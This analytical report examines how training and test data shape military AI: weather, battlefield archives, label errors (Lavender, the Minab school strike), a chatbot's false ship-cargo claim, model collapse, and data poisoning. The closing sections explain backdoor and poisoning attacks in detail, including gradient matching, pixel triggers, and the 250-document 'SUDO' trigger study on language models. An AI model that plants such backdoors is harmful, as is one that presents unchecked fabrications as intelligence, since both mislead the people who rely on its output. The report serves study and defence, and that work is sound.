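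Reporting the two seasons separately would fix this if the test contains enough snow images. With 200 snow images, a measured accuracy of 60 percent means a true accuracy of roughly 53 to 67 percent. With 20, the range is about 40 to 80 percent, which is too wide to plan with. Snow images also vary in difficulty, since a tank on an open white field is much easier to find than one among snow-covered trees.

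### What weather and terrain do in practice

The effect of weather alone is hard to measure because no two real flights are identical. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, avoided this problem by rendering the same simulated city scenes in clear and bad weather, with every drone in the same position. Across several detectors, snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7. False alarms hardly changed, so an operator who sees fewer detections on the screen can't tell whether there are fewer drones or the software is missing them.

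In real footage, however, drones were easier to detect in winter. With cameras in the same positions in both seasons, a detector built for cluttered scenes missed 31 percent of drones in summer and 21 percent in winter at one site, and 8 and 3 percent at another. Both sites had trees behind the drones, and bare branches probably hide less than leaves. *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025) also reported better landmine detection from the air in winter, with average scores of 29 percent at noon in May and 51 percent on January afternoons. A label such as "winter" is therefore too coarse for a test report, because falling snow makes detection harder and bare trees probably make it easier.

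The best-known military figures are from early 2024 and describe models that are now old. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, relayed a Bloomberg report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time and only 30 percent in snow. York's article gives no snow figure for the soldiers, so it is unclear how much of Maven's drop came from poor training data and how much from snow that hid tanks from everyone.

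In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson recounts that Maven's software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight on the long columns of tanks heading for Kyiv, and the software began to find things. New data can therefore help within days, but images of tanks driving in columns towards Kyiv are a narrow sample of how tanks look in winter.

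Models also failed in conditions other than snow. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, reports that models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also performed poorly on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

### The Ukrainian archive

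Ukraine has the largest known collection of labelled images from a current war. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the collection contains 5 million frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aerial targets. Most come from DELTA, the country's battlefield management system. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site citing The New York Times, adds that the platform holding the collection, Avengers Labs, also stores sound and text, and that its pictures include thermal images and show tanks in winter and trucks in the dark.

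Five million frames would make less than 56 hours of video at 25 frames a second. There is far more unlabelled footage. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, reported more than two million hours of drone video, with over five terabytes arriving daily. Labelling all of it would be pointless because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. It matters which frames people chose, but the ministry does not break the five million down by season, sensor or region.

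Software trained on the archive processes more than 100,000 drone feeds a month and, by the ministry's account, detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. Calculating that percentage requires a count of all the targets, which presumably came from people finding them in the first place. People and software are both most likely to miss the best-hidden vehicles. If people missed one vehicle in five, and the software missed the same ones, the true detection rate is 56 percent.

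The ministry gives no false alarm rate either, and a detector can reach any detection rate by flagging enough objects. According to Fakti.bg, the head of one company that trained a model on the platform put its false signals below 5 percent, but this was during training, and the company has an interest in reporting a low number. False alarms can be much more of a problem in the field. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce about a thousand incorrect detections.

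Developers describe the data as valuable and uneven. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" says the hard part is getting enough cleaned and properly labelled data, and that data quality matters far more than model quality. A colleague, "Jack", points out that tracking at night with a thermal camera and tracking by day with an ordinary one are separate tasks that need their own training and tests. Merlin Hipp, whose German company trained its system on millions of videos, puts more weight on volume.

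The German thermal experiments mostly support Walrus. On their largest test set, Lenhard and colleagues got scores from 0.65 to 0.76 when they changed only the model, and from 0.13 to 0.75 when they changed only the training data. A larger training set did not always give a higher score. Among models trained on other collections, the best one used about 18,000 frames and beat one trained on nearly 50,000.

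### How long the data last and how far they travel

Steckler and Winter-Levy warn that battlefield data lose value as a conflict changes character. None of the Ukrainian accounts gives a rate, though CEPA describes innovation cycles at the front lasting months or even weeks. Suppose an archive grew evenly for four years and the enemy's current armour appeared six months ago. About seven-eighths of the tank images, both in the archive and in any test set drawn from it at random, would predate that armour. A developer could measure the decay by training a model on footage up to a certain month and testing it separately on each later month.

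Some training footage goes out of date faster than the rest. Old footage still shows what trees, roads and ordinary lorries look like through a drone's camera, and a tank's hull changes less than the cage on top of it. Drones change quickly, so a model for intercepting them probably needs newer examples than a model for finding howitzers.

Data from one war may be of little use in another. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that American and Israeli combat data cannot replace Ukraine's because they come largely from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents. By the same reasoning, the Ukrainian archive, which covers a land war over fields, woods and towns, would help little with picking out destroyers in the Pacific.

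Britain is the first foreign partner, and Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reports that the first technology from the partnership should protect a British defence site from protesters and spies, and could later be used at airports, prisons and railways. A figure crawling through bushes near a Ukrainian trench is quite likely to be a soldier, but near a British base it is more likely to be a protester, a birdwatcher or a child. The developers will need British examples to correct for differences in how common threats are and in what the same appearance indicates.

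### Failures nobody can list in advance

Snow in Ukraine was predictable. The failures that give Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* its title are not, although they are certain to happen.

A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a certain kind of scene occurs in one drone feed in 10,000 and always causes the model to make an error. A test on 5,000 randomly chosen feeds has a 61 percent chance of containing no such scene, since $(1-1/10{,}000)^{5{,}000}\approx 0.61$. In a system that processes 100,000 feeds a month, like Ukraine's, the scene would appear about ten times a month. If there are a hundred different scenes of this kind, the test will probably miss around 60 of them, and together the hundred will cause about 1,000 errors a month, a total that is fairly predictable even though the next error is not.

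Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 sales presentation in which a sensor company's executive demonstrated an algorithm that could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets. Soldiers who know of such a fault can watch for it, but they have no reason to watch for one that never appeared in testing, such as an infrared sensor mistaking a cluster of radiators for a group of people. Holland Michel told the magazine that errors can also cascade. If a drone wrongly rates an area as almost free of civilians, soldiers acting on that rating may have no reason or time to check it.

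In UNIDIR's announcement of the study, Holland Michel went further and called autonomous systems unique because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". That is too strong as a general rule, because planners can foresee snow, fog, dusk and a new model of camera, and can test for each of them. Calling failures in those conditions unforeseeable would give planners an excuse to skip the tests.

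### Synthetic images as a remedy

If nobody has filmed a tank in fog, engineers can try to create synthetic images of one, either by rendering a three-dimensional model of the tank in a simulated landscape or by having an image generator work from a description. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, finds such images useful both for widening a training set and for testing one condition at a time, as in the weather experiment above. The main drawback it describes is that models trained on synthetic images perform worse on real ones.

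This loss is large for military vehicles. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise 15 vehicle types, including the Leopard tank and a Scania truck, and tested it on 449 real photographs. The scores are mean average precision in percent.

| Training images | 8 real per type | 24 real per type |
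|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, generated and simulated | 79.1 | 88.4 |

Training on 2,250 simulated images alone gave a score of 26.6, less than half the score from the 120 real photographs in the first column. Adding simulated images to those 120 photographs raised the score by 15 points, while adding 240 more real photographs raised it by 20. Synthetic images help most when real ones are very scarce, but even then a few hundred real photographs help more.

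The generator had learned each vehicle from the same 8 or 24 photographs and tended to draw it from the front, whatever viewpoint the description specified. When Fokkinga and colleagues forced the viewpoint with outlines from three-dimensional models, the best result with 8 real photographs rose to 82.7. The test pictures came from the web and mostly showed vehicles close up, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method would work on a distant tank in compressed drone video.

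Simulation alone has done better with radar. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radio echoes as an aircraft moves, and software can calculate those echoes from physical laws. With French defence funding, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, trained models only on simulated images and tested them on MSTAR, a public American set of real radar images of ten vehicle types. Models trained with one simulator, which identifies typical reflecting shapes such as plates and corners, reached 80.6 percent accuracy. Those trained with another, which traces rays as they bounce off the vehicle, reached 86.4 percent from the same three-dimensional vehicle models. Combining the two simulators raised accuracy to 87.9 percent. The choice of simulator alone changed accuracy by almost six percentage points, and an army without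 real images to test on would not know which to choose.

The errors were uneven, with the combined model mistaking a fifth of T-72 tanks for the older T-62. Good results can also be fragile. Camus and colleagues note that earlier methods reached almost 95 percent on another data set, whose makers had matched the simulations closely to the real vehicles, but dropped to 66 percent in a slightly less favourable setting. The newer work used vehicle models from the internet without such matching, which is closer to what an army knows about an enemy's vehicles.

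Synthetic images can show a known tank in any weather, so they are useful when the model's inputs change. They cannot reveal how many tanks the enemy has moved, or that crews have started welding on a new kind of cage. But once one photograph of the cage arrives, a modeller can add the cage to the simulated tank and render it from every side within days, much sooner than drones could film it.

Training drone detectors on simulated weather has had mixed results on real footage. When Lenhard and colleagues added 55,000 images with rain, fog, snow and seasonal foliage to a large training set, the detectors placed their boxes more accurately on one real data set but missed about as many drones as before. On another, the share of missed drones fell by 4.4 percentage points. When they instead replaced some of the ordinary synthetic images with the same number of weather images, the detectors did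 not consistently improve on the public data sets. Those data sets contain hardly any falling snow or fog, because few people have filmed drones in bad weather. It is still unknown whether simulated fog prepares a detector for real fog, and testing this will require real footage of drones in fog.

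## Wrong labels, outdated records and machine-written reports

Even clear footage needs correct labels. Contractors and agency analysts draw boxes around objects in images, while intelligence and targeting staff decide that a building is a headquarters or that a phone belongs to a fighter. To check how often they are right, an army needs ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the label. A hospital can check a radiologist's reading of a scan against a tissue sample, but an air force rarely controls the place it has bombed, so nobody from its side inspects most of the sites.

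American forces assess their strikes in stages. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, describes two early stages that establish whether a strike hit and damaged the intended target, and a third in which analysts review all the satellite images and other intelligence. The early stages can confirm that a missile hit the planned coordinates without confirming that the building there matched its description in the target file. The third stage takes time, and analysts have a lot to review. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, and 13,000 within a month. If engineers later train a model on strike records, an entry that reads "headquarters, destroyed" looks like a confirmed example of a headquarters, although the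 early stages confirmed only the destruction.

Inspection would not settle every label. It can confirm that a vehicle is a tank, but whether a man is a combatant depends on what he does and which definition the annotator applies. Two careful annotators with the same file can disagree about a police officer on an armed group's payroll, or a driver who once carried ammunition, without either making a mistake.

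### Random errors and one-sided errors

Random errors in the test labels make a good model look worse than it is. Take a choice between two labels, such as military and civilian. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy and $r$ the share of test labels that are wrong at random. The model gets a mark when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-r)+(1-a)r$$

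If a model's true accuracy is 95 percent and one test label in ten is wrong, its measured accuracy is 86 percent. Even a perfect model would score only 90 percent. An engineer who knows the share of wrong labels, $r$, can recover the true accuracy by subtracting $r$ from the measured accuracy and dividing the result by $1-2r$.

The share of wrong labels could well be higher than one in ten. If the people who labeled the test data were only as accurate as those in the 2024 comparison with Maven, who were right 84 percent of the time, a model that is right 95 percent of the time would score about 81 percent. Annotators at a desk should do better than people working under pressure, but even public data sets of everyday pictures and text contain errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) that, on average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels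 were wrong across ten widely used data sets.

The formula holds only if the model's errors are independent of the annotators' errors. A model that learned to copy all the annotators' mistakes would score 100 percent on their labels while being right 90 percent of the time.

In training, random errors do surprisingly little harm. Let $\eta$ be the true share of fighters among people who look alike in the data. As with the tanks under nets, the model reproduces the labelled share, and it answers "fighter" if that share is above one half. Random errors at rate $r$ turn the true share into

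$$\tilde\eta=\eta(1-2r)+r$$

which is above one half exactly when $\eta$ is, as long as $r$ is below one half. The answer stays the same, though engineers need more examples to be sure of it. With $r$ at 20 percent, a borderline case needs about 2.8 times as many.

One-sided errors move the answer itself. If annotators label a share $q$ of the other people as fighters and never make the opposite mistake, the labelled share becomes

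$$\tilde\eta=\eta+q(1-\eta)$$

This exceeds one half when $\eta$ is greater than $(0.5-q)/(1-q)$. With $q$ at 30 percent, the model outputs "fighter" for any group in which more than 29 percent are fighters.

An invented group of 1,000 people, 350 of them fighters, shows the difference.

| | Correct labels | Random errors, 20% of everyone | One-sided errors, 30% of non-fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
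| Fighters labelled "fighter" | 350 | 280 | 350 |
| Others labelled "fighter" | 0 | 130 | 195 |
| Wrong labels in total | 0 | 200 | 195 |
| Share labelled "fighter" | 35% | 41% | 54.5% |
| Model's answer for the group | not a fighter | not a fighter | fighter |

The one-sided column has slightly fewer wrong labels, but it is the only one in which the model flags all 1,000 people, 650 of them wrongly. An enemy who wanted this result would choose the same one-sided pattern of errors.

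Random and systematic labelling errors also need different remedies. If three annotators label each image independently and each is wrong 10 percent of the time at random, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. Voting doesn't help when all three follow the same faulty instruction, even though the project has paid for three sets of labels. Rewriting the instruction is easy once someone notices that it is wrong.

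### Lavender and the meaning of "operative"

The best-known allegation of overly broad labels concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers for the Israeli magazine +972. They described software that rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. They said that early in the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer had worked with the data scientists who trained Lavender and objected that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. Their training examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry.

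Labelling rescue workers as operatives in the training data would be a one-sided error. Rescue workers travel to bombed buildings, talk to local officials, and may change phones or addresses often in a war. A model trained on those labels would learn to treat these habits as signs of a fighter and count them against other rescue workers whom nobody had listed. Abraham's sources named police and civil defence workers among the people Lavender marked by mistake.

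Lavender's reported error rate is 10 percent, based on officers' manual check of a random sample of several hundred people it had marked. The army approved its wide use after this check. At that rate, marking 37,000 people would produce about 3,700 errors. If the sample had 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 14 percent, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people.

The larger uncertainty is what the checkers counted as a correct label. They were testing for a link to Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, so people with civilian posts could have counted. If one in five of the people they confirmed held only a civilian post, 72 percent of the marked people would be fighters, not 90 percent. Later reviews probably corrected few errors. Officers told Abraham they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm the person was male.

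The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. No outsider has inspected the system, so the public cannot verify whether it made predictions. The officers are anonymous, but several gave detailed accounts from direct experience. Even if Lavender is only a database, a loose definition would mislead analysts, because someone who looks up a name and finds "operative" cannot tell that the word covers ambulance crews.

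### A school in an old record

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported at least 182, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Satellite images show that the school and a Revolutionary Guard base shared a compound in 2013, but that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance.

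The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes to the building and recorded them in 2019, but in a tool with no connection to the official targeting database, MIDB. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, and nobody updated its entry in MIDB. The database dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in the data. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, then created the strike coordinates from the outdated information, according to preliminary findings in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

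*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays CNN's finding that the targeting platform had alerts prompting staff to verify old records again, and that senior commanders set these alerts aside. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which makes sense for protecting aircrews. But a base that has become a school no longer looks threatening, so its record would be among the last to be updated.

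Updating every record is slow. The Los Angeles Times reports that after relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American staff needed more than a year to update critical information on several thousand targets there. Errors also build up unnoticed. If 1 percent of military sites pass into civilian use each year, about 96 of every 1,000 records left unchecked for a decade will be wrong.

How much AI contributed is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They said that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound had probably been on a list for years. Albergotti added that software comparing old and new satellite images might have detected the new walls. According to a later report, Outlook India's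 *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Pentagon investigators found that excessive reliance on AI-assisted targeting had contributed, and that Central Command staff apparently expected Palantir's Maven software to detect stale intelligence.

These accounts are compatible. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out, nothing published establishes that an AI system decided to attack the school, and Central Command maintains that humans make the final decision. Staff may still have skipped a check because they believed the software had done it. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, but software can work as programmed and still display an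 outdated record if nobody designed it to flag old records.

The investigator's report reached Central Command in April but has not been made public. In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The third stage of damage assessment, which would have produced the ground truth needed to correct the database, had not begun by early July. A US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, while another source said both could have gone ahead together.

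A United Nations fact-finding mission did publish its conclusions in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and ruled out a stray missile because the school building was the intended point of impact, Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports. The White House and State Department rejected the findings. The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This fits poorly with the explanation that an outdated record led to the strike, since such a record describes what a building is used for rather than who is inside it. Both the record and the intelligence could have played a part, and the unreleased report may explain how.

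Nothing public suggests that bad training data caused the strike. People and software used the old entry as an input when they chose targets. Correcting it would have fixed the problem, but retraining Maven on better examples would have left it unchanged. The same entry could still corrupt training data later. If engineers take their labels from the targeting database, a recent picture of a playground and a school gate enters the training set as "naval facility", and the model learns to identify similar buildings as naval facilities.

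Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. The Pentagon introduced such an effort in June. This check should work well for a school that appears in online business listings, as this one did, but less well for a clinic that opened last month. An enemy could also register a false school.

### A false claim in the standard format

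In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public material with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews, the analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report. Armed troops prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials re-examined the evidence and called off the operation.

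This account comes from four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, and the many articles about the incident all repeat CNN's report. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Neither the Pentagon nor the Special Operations Command branch that supplied the data commented. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the same sources said similar errors had happened before.

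The second use of AI probably made the error harder to catch. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers know to be careful with text in a chatbot window, but in a formal report the same text appears to have a trained analyst's judgement behind it. Schuler also reports that the US military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

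Officials caught this report, and nobody has reported that it entered a training set. A less dramatic report could easily enter one. Suppose a chatbot wrongly writes that a small freighter belongs to a smuggling network, an analyst files the claim, and no operation follows that would prompt anyone to check it. A month later, another analyst asks about the freighter, and a retrieval system supplies the filed report as evidence. The second analyst cites it in a summary, so the archive now holds two documents that appear to agree. When engineers collect reports to train the next language model, they take both. If somebody finds the mistake and withdraws the first report, the summary remains unless the archive records where its claim came from.

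The volume of use makes this a practical worry. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* cites the department's count of tens of millions of prompts on the GenAI.mil portal in five months. If staff filed 1% of the answers to 20 million prompts, and 1% of those filed answers contained a serious error, the archives would gain 2,000 false documents. Both percentages are guesses, and much of the portal's use is routine paperwork, where an error matters less.

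### Models trained on model output

Image labels go round the same loop when engineers retrain a recognition model on its own earlier answers. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the share of human work. Let $h$ be the error rate of human labels, and suppose each new model makes $d$ percentage points more errors than its training labels contain. Engineers fill a share $m$ of every new training set with the previous model's unchecked answers. After many rounds, the model's error rate settles at

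$$h+\frac{d}{1-m}$$

If $h$ is 2 percent and $d$ is 3 percent, a model trained only on human labels has an error rate of 5 percent. The rate settles at 8 percent if half the labels come from the previous model, and at 32 percent if nine-tenths do. If all the labels come from the previous model, the rate rises by three percentage points each round without levelling off. These figures overstate the effect of random errors, which training partly averages out, but are more accurate for errors that mostly go in one direction.

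Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested the extreme case with text in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping a tenth of the original text in each round reduced the damage considerably.

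When models are trained on machine-written reports, rare material disappears first, including the unusual weapons that may matter most to an army. If one intelligence report in 1,000 mentions a particular missile launcher, and a model writes 1,000 new reports with the same frequencies, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions it. In that case, a successor trained only on the new reports has no examples of the launcher, and no later generation can recover it.

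Armies would rarely throw away their old reports, however, and keeping them can limit the error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved for a simple statistical model that error grows with every generation if new machine-made data replace the old (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024). If engineers add the new data to the old instead, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-generation level. Experiments with language and image models showed the same pattern.

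Even when the error is limited, more data may not help. Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed in another theoretical setting that even one machine-made example in 1,000 can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. An army that doubles its archive with chatbot summaries may therefore improve its next model very little, even if that model does not start producing nonsense.

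Checking the output before training on it can prevent the decline. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that even an imperfect checker could select machine-made examples well enough for this to work, in a mathematical task and in summarising news. But the checker needs information that separates good examples from bad ones. The officials who stopped the boarding had that information because they went back to the intelligence about the cargo. An engineer who assembles a training set two years later may have only the finished report, in the same format as all the others.

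## How deliberate poisoning changes a model

An attacker who wants a model to make a particular mistake has to work out what training data would produce it. The amount of poisoned data needed varies widely between published experiments. One attack worked with 0.00016 percent of the training text poisoned, while another mostly failed with 20 percent of the training images poisoned.

### Choosing data by the model they produce

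Suppose engineers hold clean examples $D_c$ and an attacker slips in poisoned examples $D_p$. Let $A(\theta)$ measure how far a model with parameters $\theta$ is from what the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{D_p}\; A\big(\hat\theta(D_p)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(D_p)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_c\cup D_p}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)$$

The right-hand side describes ordinary training, which the engineers carry out in good faith. The attacker controls only $D_p$ and has to choose it so that this training produces the wrong parameters.

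*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this formula and explains why it is hard to solve. The poisoned data affect the attacker's goal only through training, so measuring the exact effect of one candidate set requires training a whole model on it. Attackers instead use shortcuts such as gradient matching. They adjust the pixels of the poisoned images until training on those images would shift the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training directly on the wrong answer.

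An attacker needs a model to make this calculation. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the clean data, the network's design and the training procedure, and they report that the attack is much less successful when the attacker has to use a substitute model. Keeping these details secret therefore gives an army some protection, though less if it starts from a public model. Secrecy also gives less protection against a simple backdoor, because an attacker can add a marker to some images and change their labels without calculating anything.

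### What different aims cost

The crudest attacks aim to make a model worse at everything. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave random wrong labels to 5, 10 or 20 percent of 8,000 small pictures of digits or clothing, and trained three simple classifiers on them. At 20 percent, the worst-affected classifier lost seven percentage points of accuracy, and the most robust one lost less than one. This fits the earlier calculation that random errors rarely change a model's answer. An attacker would have falsified 1,600 labels to do this damage, and any ordinary test would reveal it.

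Language models also get worse gradually as the poisoned share of their training data, $\varepsilon$, rises. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) proved in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that if the loss varies smoothly with $\varepsilon$, the damage from a small share generally grows as $\varepsilon^2$, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. In the models they trained, the damage instead grew as a fractional power of $\varepsilon$ that varied with model size and training length. They suggest that rare but informative examples cause the difference. In their simplified model, the power can fall below one, in which case a tenth of the poison does more than a tenth of the damage.

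An attacker may instead want the model to get one chosen case wrong, such as a photograph of a particular aircraft. Xu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a public collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They tried to get each of 100 plane photographs classified as each of the nine other classes. Altering 1 percent of the training images succeeded 79 percent of the time on average, but results varied between attacks. Of the attacks, 59 percent succeeded in all eight trials and 17 percent succeeded in three or fewer.

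The attack's success depended partly on how consistently a model classified the photograph while training on clean data. For some of the classes the attacker aimed at, the attack succeeded 94 percent of the time on photographs classified inconsistently and 47 percent of the time on those classified consistently. Poisoning is therefore probably more likely to make a model misclassify a tank under a net, which a clean model would classify less consistently, than a tank in an open field. Engineers who hold clean data can use the same measure to list the cases that most need protection.

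In these attacks, known as clean-label attacks, every label was correct. The attacker changed only the pixels, too slightly for a person to see, so an annotator who checked a poisoned picture of a bird would find a bird labelled "bird". Attacks that also change the label are easier to carry out but easier to catch, since a second annotator can see that the label is wrong.

For a backdoor, $A$ consists of the error on ordinary inputs and the failure to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, and the attacker wants both to be low. Khan and Abusaqer stamped a three-by-three-pixel white square in the corner of some training pictures and changed their labels to one fixed class. The backdoor then worked on 97 to 100 percent of test pictures with the square. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in 16 of 18 tests, and by 3.3 points in the worst. The lowest poisoning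 rate they tried was 5 percent, or 400 pictures, so the experiment does not show how few would have been enough.

### Twenty marked tanks

A backdoor can require altering very few images. In a hypothetical version of the orange-panel backdoor described earlier, the training set has 10,000 images, half of tanks and half of trucks. The attacker adds the panel to 20 of the tank images and relabels them as trucks, a poisoning rate of 0.2 percent.

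Let the model compute a score $s$ for each image and report "truck" with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. An ordinary tank scores $-4$, which is a 2 percent probability of "truck". A panel adds an amount $w$ to the score, and training has to set $w$. No clean image has a panel, so $w$ affects only the poisoned images. Engineers usually also add a small penalty on large parameters, here $w^2/2$, to keep a model from relying too heavily on a few examples. With $k$ poisoned images, training minimises

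$$k\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,4-w}\big)+\frac{w^2}{2}$$

With five poisoned images, the model assigns a 34 percent probability of "truck" to a tank with a panel, so it still classifies it as a tank. The probability rises to 50 percent with eight poisoned images, 75 percent with 20, and 93 percent with 100. The clean images do not appear in the formula, so even if the army added a million more of them, 20 poisoned images would still be enough to make the model classify the tank as a truck.

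This depends on the penalty. If engineers increase it in proportion to the size of the data set, the poisoned share matters again and more clean data helps. A real network must also detect orange panels with parameters that serve other purposes, because it has none reserved for them. The white square in Khan and Abusaqer's pictures is close to the ideal case, because their two linear classifiers have a separate parameter for every pixel and the corner of a picture of a digit is almost always empty.

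The poisoned images hardly affect unmarked tanks. Even if the model ignored the panels, only 20 of 5,000 tank labels would be wrong, which would lower its confidence in "tank" by about 0.4 percentage points. Changing the answer for unmarked tanks takes many more wrong labels, because by the earlier calculation the attacker needs more than half of the labels in the group. If 300 of the tanks are under nets, as before, the attacker would need to change more than 150 labels in that group.

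| Images the model should call "truck" | Labels to change | Poisoning rate | Errors in an ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks with an orange panel | 20 | 0.2% | almost none |
| Tanks under nets | 151 of 300 | 1.5% | 3% of images |
| All tanks | 2,501 of 5,000 | 25% | 50% of images |

An attacker who targets a small group that the model already distinguishes, such as tanks under nets, gets a useful result by poisoning 1.5 percent of the training data and does not need a trigger.

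### Two hundred and fifty documents

The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data comes from language models. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. With three quantities of poison and three runs of each combination, this came to 72 models.

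Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this harmless effect partly because they could measure it during training, without first turning the model into a chatbot. They measured perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as success.

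The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest one.

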